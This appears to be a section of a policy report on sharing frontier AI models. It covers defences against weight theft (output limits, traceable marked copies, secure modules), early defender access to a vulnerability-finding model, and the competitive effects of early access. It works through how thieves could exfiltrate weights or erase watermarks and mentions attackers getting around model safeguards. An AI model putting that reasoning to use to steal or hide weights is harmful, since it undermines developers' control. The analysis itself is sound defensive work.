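Because weights are much larger than a model's answers, a developer can help protect the weights by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold them.

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry them out in about 13 minutes. If outgoing data is limited to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days, during which somebody may notice it or the developer may release a better model. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who takes over the software can't remove it. The limit then slows a theft even if nobody detects it.

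A daily limit on outgoing data gives less protection to a busy public service. A service that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, already sends out about 35 gigabytes a day, more than three times the limit in the example. If the developer raised the limit to 35 gigabytes, a thief who could use all of it would have the weights in 29 days, though in practice the thief would have to leave room for real answers. Searching the output for hidden data also helps, because a thief who could hide stolen data in only 1% of the output would need about eight years.

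RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and easy to live with and others thought ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different services. A ministry with 1,000 staff who each receive 50,000 tokens a day would need 200 megabytes a day. A daily limit of one gigabyte would allow five times that, and stealing a terabyte would take nearly three years. Such limits may therefore suit a single recipient much better than a developer with millions of customers.

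The limit must be below S divided by T, where S is the size of the smallest copy worth stealing and T is how long the weights must stay secret. A thief can shrink the file first by storing each weight less precisely, and the leaked Mistral model was still very usable when stored this way. At half a byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. To protect them for a year, the developer must set the limit below about 1.4 gigabytes a day. That is plenty for the ministry, but it would restrict a public service to about 4,000 tokens a second.

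A daily limit on outgoing data protects the weights less when several sites hold copies. An intruder who gets into ten sites that each allow 10 gigabytes a day can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 10 days instead of 100. The developer should therefore calculate the limit for all sites together, at least if one attacker could plausibly break into several.

Limits on outgoing data also obstruct legitimate work. The SL5 draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several buildings. Developers can reduce outgoing data by discarding a model's reasoning and sending only its answer. For research, a powerful model inside the enclave could write a short experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

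A limit on outgoing data protects an honest recipient against remote intruders and against employees who cannot reach the hardware. It does little against a dishonest recipient, who owns the building and can disconnect the device that enforces the limit or carry a drive out of the building. The developer has to rely on encryption for protection against that kind of recipient.

### Copies that identify a leaker

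Some recipients need a readable copy of the weights, and neither encryption nor a limit can stop them from passing it on. The developer can still give each recipient a slightly different version, so that it can trace a leaked file to its source.

One way to trace a leaked copy to its recipient is to secretly pick 10,000 of the model's trillion weights and nudge each one slightly up or down, in a different random pattern for every recipient. If a copy leaks, the developer compares it with each recipient's pattern. The leaker's pattern should match in all 10,000 places, while any other recipient's should match in about 5,000 by chance, with a standard deviation of 50.

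This large difference makes the marks hard to erase. Suppose the leaker retrains the model and scrambles half of them. The 5,000 untouched marks still match, and about half of the scrambled ones match by chance, for a total of about 7,500, which is 50 standard deviations above what chance alone would produce. Even if only a tenth of the marks survive, the total is about 5,500, still far too many for a coincidence. With 200 recipients, the chance that even 5,300 marks match for any innocent recipient is less than one in a million.

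Two recipients could compare their copies and scramble every weight that differs. But their patterns would agree in about 5,000 places, and the marks left there would still identify both of them. A larger group could do more damage. Rounding is a simpler threat, because storing weights less precisely erases very small nudges. The developer can make the nudges bigger, which somewhat reduces the model's quality, or add them after rounding.

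A mark shows which organisation's copy leaked, but not which employee was responsible or whether the copy was stolen. The developer also needs the leaked file to read the mark, so the mark won't expose a spy service that keeps the weights to itself. If a thief offers the model as a hosted service, the developer can only send queries and would need a different kind of mark, such as an unusual answer to a secret question.

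Hurel and colleagues recommend watermarking a model's text as a protection against theft. These watermarks could help to show that somebody has trained a student model on the text, but they do not identify who leaked a weights file.

Marked copies seem cheap and fairly robust, and they should at least deter a careless employee. But there is little public evidence that developers use them, and even Mistral's watermark may have been the same in every copy.

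### Secure weight modules

Banks keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small tamper-resistant computers that use a key without releasing it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI. A secure weight module would contain the weights and the chips to run them, accept queries and return only answers. The developer could set its output limit before delivery, and the recipient could not change it.

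Such a module would be far harder to build than the ones banks use. A typical key is 32 bytes long, while a trillion weights take up about 30 billion times as much space and need many powerful chips to run. The weights also have to be unencrypted while the chips calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the part that stores the keys. If the module detects an attack, it could erase its contents. A false alarm would interrupt the service but not destroy the model, because the developer would still have the original.

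The module would appeal to recipients because it would not need a connection to the developer. An isolated laboratory could run a frontier model on its own site, and the developer would depend less on the laboratory's honesty. If the module also contained a reliable clock, its permission to run could expire on an agreed date.

The field still has to design and build a tamper-proof module, which experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked eighth among the most important priorities. Other proposals are also at an early stage. Gomes cites research on chips that would allow only one copy of a model to run at a time or would not work outside a permitted region.

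| Protection | Does it work against the recipient itself? | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Partly; weak against physical attacks | Available in commercial accelerators, with gaps |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardly, if the recipient controls the hardware | In use at Anthropic, by its own account; hardware enforcement is part of the SL5 draft |
| Marked copies | Only by tracing a leak afterwards | Mistral reported a watermark in 2024; individual marks are unconfirmed |
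| Secure weight module | Yes, if it works as intended | Not yet developed |

New hardware protections take years to reach data centres. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chipmakers while a chip's basic design is still open, because chipmakers cannot add these features later. Recipients of weights in the next year or two will have to run them on chips whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

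## Early access for defenders and the case for a head start

Some frontier models are so good at finding flaws in software that their developers give defenders access to them before anyone else. Defenders use the model to find flaws, the software's owners repair them, and attackers who later get a similar model have fewer left to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented example. Its partners got hosted access, not the weights, as did participants in OpenAI's comparable programmes.

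### The premises and how to test them

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a general version of the idea, called "differential access", in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). The paper describes three approaches, which become stricter as a model's hacking abilities become more dangerous. Under "Promote Access", a developer releases the model widely and helps defenders adopt it. Under "Manage Access", only vetted users get the riskier abilities. Under "Deny by Default", almost nobody gets them, but the institute still wants some defenders to have access so that they can prepare for attackers with similar tools.

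A head start for defenders reduces the harm from later attacks only if several things are true about software and the people who attack it:

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model finds serious flaws that defenders would otherwise miss | Most of its reports are false, trivial or already known, or public models find the same flaws |
| Owners repair the flaws, and users install the repairs, before attackers have a similar model | Repairs take longer than rivals need to catch up |
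| Attackers' later tools would find mostly the same flaws | Different models find different flaws in the same code |
| The supply of flaws is small enough for repairs to reduce it | Repeated scans of the same code keep finding as many new flaws |
| Early access helps defenders more than attackers | Recipients or intruders exploit the flaws before owners repair them |

Suppose an attacker's later model would find 100 flaws in a program. If defenders have found 80 of these and the owner has repaired 60 in time, 40 remain. If the owner has repaired only 10, 90 remain, and a better model for defenders would hardly change that. An attacker may need only one flaw, so cutting the number from 100 to 40 may not protect a particular program. But it makes an easy flaw harder to find, and it can break the combinations of several flaws that some serious attacks need.

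### What Glasswing's partners received

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most are large technology companies, such as Apple, Cisco and NVIDIA, but they also include the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

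Partners send queries through Anthropic's API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies are also launch partners, and they may well have the weights on their machines, but they would have them as cloud hosts, not as members of Glasswing. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners pay $25 per million tokens they send and $125 per million they receive.

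In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

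### How many of the flaws are real

There is good evidence that Mythos Preview can find flaws that people and older tools missed. Before the launch, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times without detecting it. Anthropic reported both flaws, and the developers have fixed them.

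The totals are harder to assess. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) says that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of these had been independently confirmed or how many had been repaired by partners. It argued that releasing details before the flaws were repaired would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws, but a weaker one for withholding those counts.

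Anthropic published a much larger figure in October. Partners had found at least 129,000 "verified" flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The number comes from a survey of partners, who presumably verified the flaws themselves. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That would be about right if the other 170 or so partners had each found nearly as many flaws, but organisations with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

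Outside confirmation exists only for a separate project, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. Critics and reporters often attribute its results to Glasswing. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 (17%) of them, giving priority to those that seemed most severe. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that the firms confirmed 6,009, or 94% of those reviewed. The rate may be quite different for the rest.

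A confirmed flaw also isn't always important. The 94% includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. In the May figures, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62% of those checked) were high or critical.

Results at curl, a widely used data transfer tool, have been much worse. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity flaw. By November he had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl is only one project, but its results are a good reason not to apply the 94%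 to reports that no security firm has checked.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos is any better than other models at finding flaws. He also called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" in his June piece, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. The best evidence that Mythos is better probably comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Some of the difference may be because Mozilla worked harder the second time.

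Other people find some of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes one in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet traffic, that the security firm AISLE found and helped repair well before Anthropic reported it. Such cases weaken the claim that defenders needed Mythos, but they support the premise that attackers with later tools would find the flaws defenders have already found.

VulnCheck also treats a jump in "duplicates" on Anthropic's list, from two in September to well over 1,600 in November, as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. This seems to be a misreading, since a duplicate is a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

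There is little evidence yet on whether the number of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. The number of candidate flaws in the open-source scan rose by nearly 15,000 between May and November, but Anthropic may have scanned more software. To find out, somebody would have to scan the same version of a program repeatedly, with equal effort and increasingly capable models, and see whether new finds become rare.

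### How many owners have repaired

Punto Informatico reports that by October software makers had released more than 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found. One patch can repair many flaws, so the share of flaws repaired could be well above 7%, the ratio of patches to flaws. Partners can also repair their own online services without announcing it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair.

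The open-source scan has better records. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the May figures, so readers can measure progress.

| Anthropic's open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
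| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, maintainers patched 532 flaws while the number of reports rose by almost 3,500. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The share patched is low partly because maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

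The true share of flaws repaired is probably somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing a notice, and Anthropic may miss the change. About 1,100 of the early reports also went to maintainers unchecked, at their request, so some were surely false alarms that needed no repair.

VulnCheck calls the results "a staggering failure" and counts only 217 repairs. KIberblick traced that number to entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's list of individual flaws, while the dashboard's 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released. The higher number seems fairer. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data about software flaws, but its main complaint, that far more flaws have been found than repaired, is correct by either count.

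Anthropic's own figure for repair time may be too low. In May it said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average probably covers only those 75, which would leave out the slow cases.

Most of the delay comes from the human work before and after a report. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write to the maintainers, who then have to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has also confirmed flaws that it has not had time to report.

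Owners repair flaws much faster in code they control. Companies using Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model. The premise that defenders can use a head start to repair flaws is therefore more plausible for the Glasswing corporate partners' own code than for the open-source software that they and everyone else depend on.

### Repair time against catch-up time

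The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards. They could steal one, build one, find a way around a public model's safeguards, or wait for a developer to publish the weights of one. Outsiders can estimate the timing of only the last of these with much confidence.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. With those lags counted from Glasswing's launch, an open model would typically have caught up between early August and early November. Anthropic expected defenders to have longer, writing in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months.

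| Date | Months since launch | Event or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 0 | About 50 organisations have Mythos Preview |
| 22 May | 1.5 | Maintainers have patched 97 of 1,596 reported open-source flaws |
| Early August | 4 | Open models catch up, on Epoch's estimate and the low end of the UK institute's |
| 1 September | 5 | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk |
| 2 November | 7 | Maintainers have patched 629 of 5,087 |
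| Early November | 7 | Open models catch up, on the high end of the UK institute's estimate |
| December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 | Many companies have similar models, on Anthropic's forecast |

A typical lag doesn't show exactly when an open model will match a particular closed one. A model can also match another on tests but be worse at finding flaws in real software, so attackers may have needed longer than seven months. But some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch, so the catch-up period may have started before April.

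Software developers usually publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The extra 45 days give users time to install it. These periods allow a rough test for a single flaw:

| Stage | Quick repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and reporting (invented) | 7 days | 60 days |
| Writing and releasing a patch | 14 days | 90 days |
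| Installing it | 45 days | 45 days |
| Total | 66 days | 195 days |

If attackers catch up after four months, or about 120 days, defenders can repair a flaw in time if they find it in the first 54 days and the repair is quick, but a slow repair always finishes too late. If attackers take seven months, defenders must find the flaw by day 144 for a quick repair or by day 15 for a slow one. Halving the time spent on checking and patching in the slow case would save 75 days, about the same as adding two and a half months of exclusive access. It would also help with flaws that people find without AI.

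The open-source scan probably fails this test so far, since only about an eighth of the reported flaws had a patch after seven months. Some partners very likely pass it for their own software, as Mozilla's repairs suggest, but nobody has published enough data to say how many. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since in June it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and deploying the patches. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

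### Restricting abilities instead of whole models

Glasswing at first withheld a whole model from the public. Developers can also release a model and restrict only its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. The model then refuses less of their legitimate security work. The program is closer to "Manage Access" than Glasswing was, and far more people can qualify.

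OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave the full abilities only to a small group of testers, planning to admit more defenders later. The testers' advantage was weaker safeguards rather than earlier access, since the public could use the model for writing, coding and research at about the same time.

Anthropic made the same distinction by giving one model two names. Fable, the version for everyone, has safeguards that block dangerous requests, while Mythos, the version for approved users, has fewer safeguards. Once Fable is on sale, the defenders' head start depends on how well its safeguards work, because an attacker who gets around them can use much of the ability that Mythos users have. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for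 a general release. It published its safety report on the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, only two months after Glasswing began.

By August, some defenders could benefit from Mythos without being able to query it freely. Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs, began running its scans on Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. With this very narrow form of hosted access, a customer can learn about weaknesses in the code it submits but presumably cannot ask the model to plan an attack, so it should be possible to serve many more organisations safely. A dishonest customer could still submit someone else's code.

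In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers, which offer the same models with different safeguards.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams and qualified individuals, including open-source maintainers | Incident response, analysis of malicious software and checking of flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences |
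| Specialized | A small group, vetted together with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems, transfers between banks and similar targets |

Glasswing's members moved into the Specialized tier, which removes almost all restrictions. Matching safeguards to the work seems better than keeping a single list of chosen partners, because a hospital that only wants to analyse an attack doesn't need a model that will carry one out. This approach also makes identity checks more important, because the Defense tier is open to individuals, and an attacker with a convincing fake record as a researcher would get a more useful model than the public has.

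### Organisations outside the programme

HaystackID, a company that handles data for legal disputes, noted in its newsletter that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". Early access also gives recipients a commercial advantage over excluded competitors.

Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others use. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small hospital benefits without ever using Mythos. This is a good argument for choosing the makers of shared software first, and it explains the 100 million people in Anthropic's estimate. But such repairs don't help software that the hospital commissioned for itself, and they do little for machines that nobody updates. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

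Wider access also has drawbacks. Every additional recipient is another possible source of leaks, and if nobody can check and repair the flaws that existing partners find, giving the model to more organisations mainly adds to the backlog. An excluded organisation may gain more from help with repairs than from access to the model.

### Repairs that reveal flaws

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they make their changes in public. AI models are likely to make this comparison faster, so a programme that produces thousands of patches may temporarily increase the risk to users who are slow to update.

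Delaying the details helps somewhat. For each flaw on its list, Anthropic first publishes only a hash of the description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but readers can later confirm that Anthropic had already written the description. This helps protect users while a flaw has no patch. Once a patch is public, the hash no longer hides much, and users are protected mainly by installing the patch quickly.

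The number of reports can also make it harder to keep flaws secret. KIberblick reports that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws before curl repairs them. Developers still need to patch flaws if attackers will soon be able to find them independently. The danger from patches is a reason to release them with automatic updates and to repair the most serious flaws first.

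### Misuse by recipients

A partner that scans shared software may find a flaw in a competitor's product or in a library that thousands of companies use. An employee could sell the flaw, and a government body might prefer to keep it for spying. Anthropic can close the recipient's account, but the recipient keeps any flaws it has found. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April could have kept flaws in the same way.

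The risk is smaller when a recipient can scan only its own code, since it has good reason to fix any flaws it finds there. Glasswing deliberately let partners scan open-source systems too. Requiring recipients to report any flaw in other people's software within a few days would help, but the developer would still have to compare its logs with the reports to catch a recipient that kept a flaw secret.

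There is little public evidence of misuse. By 9 November, VulnCheck had attributed 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, because attackers have less use for flaws that owners have already repaired. The count is consistent with both explanations, and it excludes flaws that partners found but never published.

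### Basic security failures

Many attacks don't need an unknown flaw. Criminals guess passwords, trick employees or use an old flaw that the victim never patched. In one case from Anthropic's own progress report, somebody took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer, which Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop. Finding flaws in the bank's software would not have removed the weakness the criminal used.

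Anthropic agrees that the basics matter, and recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and complete logs. These measures limit the damage from many kinds of attack, including attacks through unknown or unrepaired flaws. They would help even if the premise about repair time is false.

In a joint report, three security organisations (the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP) predict that attackers with AI will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They conclude that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop. If so, an organisation with few security staff should probably use a head start to improve its passwords, backups and automatic updates before it looks for unknown flaws. A maker of widely used software has a stronger reason to do both, because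 its customers cannot repair its code.

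## Effects on competition

Early access is commercially useful even when the developer grants it for security reasons. A bank that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in its own software also learns what the model can do, and it can plan products around the model before other banks have tried it. The advantage depends on others having to wait. In June 2026 the US government set up voluntary reviews that can hold back a new model for up to 30 days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) argues that this delay alone has little effect on competition because competitors all wait together, but that a company admitted early as a "trusted partner" could get ahead.

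### How a head start turns into an advantage

Chipmakers and cloud companies use early access to make a model run faster on their hardware. Each operation in a model's calculation needs a small program, called a kernel, written for a particular chip. If a new model contains an unfamiliar operation, the chip runs slow general-purpose code until engineers write a kernel for it. A company that writes the kernels before launch can offer the model cheaply on the first day.

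Other companies use early access to build products. Microsoft launched a new version of Bing in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. On the day of the release, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4. Bing's share of worldwide searches nevertheless stayed in the low single digits, so being first with a product built on the leading model was not enough to win many of Google's users.

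A close partner can learn what its supplier will build, buy and charge. A recipient can also use a model's answers to train its own model, which remains valuable even if the recipient later loses access to the original.

| Advantage | Does it require the weights? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning chips and software | Usually, because the recipient has to run the model on its own hardware | Until competitors finish the same work |
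| Building products first | No, hosted access is enough | Until competitors launch, or longer if customers stay |
| Learning a supplier's plans | No, it comes from contracts, meetings and shared staff | As long as the plans stay current |
| Training a model of one's own | No, though weights and internal signals allow more | Beyond the end of the contract |

### DeepSeek V4 and the chipmakers

The best-documented dispute over a head start concerns tuning. On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a head start of several weeks with V4, its next flagship model, but had not shown it to the American chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD. Developers normally share a major model with the leading chipmakers before release, and DeepSeek had previously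 worked closely with NVIDIA's engineers. According to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, the chairman of the US House of Representatives' committee on China said in January that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek extensive help with training V3, an earlier model.

Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. NVIDIA and AMD declined to comment, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond, and Reuters could not establish DeepSeek's reason. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the Chinese government probably wanted to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on NVIDIA's best chips, apparently in breach of export rules, and might try to hide this. Hiding it would be another motive for keeping NVIDIA's staff away, though this is a guess.

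The report does not mention weights, but the suppliers probably had them, because they had to run the model on their own chips to check that its answers were right. They could have done much of the work of making the model fast using its code with random numbers in place of the trained weights, since speed depends mostly on a model's size and structure. In either case, the exclusivity was temporary, because DeepSeek planned to publish the weights.

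Bajarin called the harm to NVIDIA and AMD "minimal". He said that few businesses run DeepSeek's models and that AI coding tools have cut the time it takes to tune software for a chip from months to weeks. His first reason applies better to Western companies than to companies in China, where DeepSeek is popular.

DeepSeek published V4 on 24 April in two sizes, Pro and Flash. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) measured how well V4 ran from the first day.

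| Chipmaker | Early access, according to Reuters | On release day |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes | Worked and was already optimised |
| NVIDIA | No | Worked well with open-source software, but not with NVIDIA's own |
| AMD | No | One or two tokens a second for each user, too slow to be useful |
| Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads | Possibly; Reuters named only Huawei | Ready, according to TrendForce |

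Huawei announced its success in a livestream within hours (Chow and Chen, *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). It credited close collaboration before the release, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. Shan and colleagues confirm that the software worked, though they had not yet published a like-for-like comparison with NVIDIA's chips. For DeepSeek's previous generation, V3 and R1, only NVIDIA's software worked on the first day.

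NVIDIA's good result may have depended on early access to V4. NVIDIA advertised release-day support without disclosing whether it had seen the model beforehand. Two open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, supported V4 on NVIDIA's chips as soon as the weights were public. V4's design is so unusual that engineers could hardly have written that support in a few hours, so somebody who worked on it probably had the model or its specifications early. DeepSeek also published some of the necessary kernels for NVIDIA's chips.

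NVIDIA's in-house software, however, could not run V4 Pro. Its programmers had hard-coded one dimension of the calculation as 4,096, which suited V4 Flash, but Pro needed 7,168. At first they removed the error message without correcting the fault, so for more than a week the software could produce nonsensical output without warning. This suggests that NVIDIA's team had not tested Pro before the release, and so supports the Reuters report.

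AMD started much further behind. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026) reports that each of its chips processed 20.4 tokens a second on 25 April and 2,256 on 21 May, a 110-fold improvement in 26 days. This overstates the gain somewhat, because on the first day the same chips could already reach 67.4 tokens a second by serving more users at an unusably slow speed. Measured from that figure, the improvement is 33-fold. In late May, AMD's chip was still about five times behind NVIDIA's comparable B200 at ordinary speeds. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to software, because the two chips have similar specifications. AMD (2026) claimed in June that its chip delivered "leading" throughput on DeepSeek's models, but this is a vendor's assessment of its own product.

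At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour per chip, processing a million tokens would cost about $27 at 20.4 tokens a second and about 25 cents at 2,256 tokens a second. Nobody would have rented AMD's chips to run V4 Pro in April, but some customers might have by late May.

According to Reuters, DeepSeek gave neither NVIDIA nor AMD early access to V4, yet NVIDIA could serve the model on the first day and AMD could not. Early access therefore seems to matter less than how many outside engineers already write software for a company's chips. It is most useful to a challenger that lacks such support, as Huawei did. The 26-day delay fits Bajarin's estimate of weeks, but it came just after the launch, when interest in a new model is probably greatest.

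Huawei may gain more from having DeepSeek as a customer than from a few weeks of tuning. Part of DeepSeek's hosted service has run on Huawei's chips since the release. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that DeepSeek expected V4 Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's new machines were available in large numbers. Huawei also said that its chips were used for part of V4 Flash's training. That kind of cooperation affects what hardware future models are designed for, which tuning would not do.

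### What several weeks are worth

Epoch AI found that the leading AI model held first place for a median of about seven weeks, so a head start of several weeks looks large by comparison. If a partner gets a future leading model four weeks before its release and the model then leads for seven weeks, the partner has it for 11 weeks before something better appears. The partner's competitors don't have the model for 36% of that time. With a six-week head start, the share is 46%.

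The comparison shows that a short delay can use up much of the time during which a model is the best available, but not how much money the delay costs. A model may lose first place by a tiny margin and remain just as useful to most customers, who rarely change suppliers as often as every seven weeks. Time in first place also varied widely, and half of the leaders lasted longer than the median. Quick turnover also limits the advantage of early access, because an excluded company may soon be able to buy a better model from someone else.

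V4 doesn't fit the comparison neatly. It was the best open model by DeepSeek's account, but it trailed the best closed models in some areas. Huawei's head start was also in tuning, not in exclusive use by customers. The head start may have lasted longer than Reuters reported, because the release came later than expected. Huawei already had the model on 25 February, 58 days before its release on 24 April. It is not known whether the American companies got it during that time.

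### What the FTC found in three cloud partnerships

A cloud company can get better information by investing in a developer than from a few weeks with a new model. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers promised to spend billions of this on their investors' cloud services.

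More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code, sometimes with a right to test or sell it. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which is distillation that the supplier knows about. FTC staff do not say whether any of this access included a readable copy of the weights.

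Much of the valuable information that companies gained from partnerships was unrelated to model weights. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one company described these employees as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. A cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and the number of customers using its partner's own service. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI hardware would have to do. This information helps a cloud company design chips and choose sites for data centres long before competitors see the same demand.

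Cloud companies that sell other developers' models can also see which models their customers use and how much, and they offer their own models in the same catalogue. They have this data even for developers with no special partnership. Microsoft's catalogue alone had nearly 1,700 models in 2024. It's unclear how often cloud companies use usage data to decide what to build.

The contracts differed on exclusivity. OpenAI had publicly named Microsoft as its only cloud provider, an arrangement the companies have since ended. Other terms required equal treatment. In at least one case, the developer could not launch a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. Such a clause benefits the partner's cloud customers, but it stops the developer from using early releases to attract customers to its own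 service. A smaller cloud company without such a clause may have to wait for new models.

FTC staff worried that cloud companies might favour their partners when chips are scarce, that developers might find it too expensive to leave, and that cloud companies might use developers' confidential information to compete with them. There was some evidence for the first concern, since one cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. But the staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or analyse the market as a court would. They also merged or hid many details to protect business secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company a finding about "at least one" partnership refers to. The documents end in September 2024.

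The partnerships have also increased competition in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic needed enormous amounts of computing power to challenge Google, and the cloud companies supplied it at a discount. Without that support, there might have been fewer frontier developers to buy from.

Two of the five FTC commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with part of the report and dissented from part of it in a statement that Ferguson wrote and Holyoak joined (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later, which made the FTC less likely to quickly bring cases over the staff's concerns.

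### Later decisions by competition authorities
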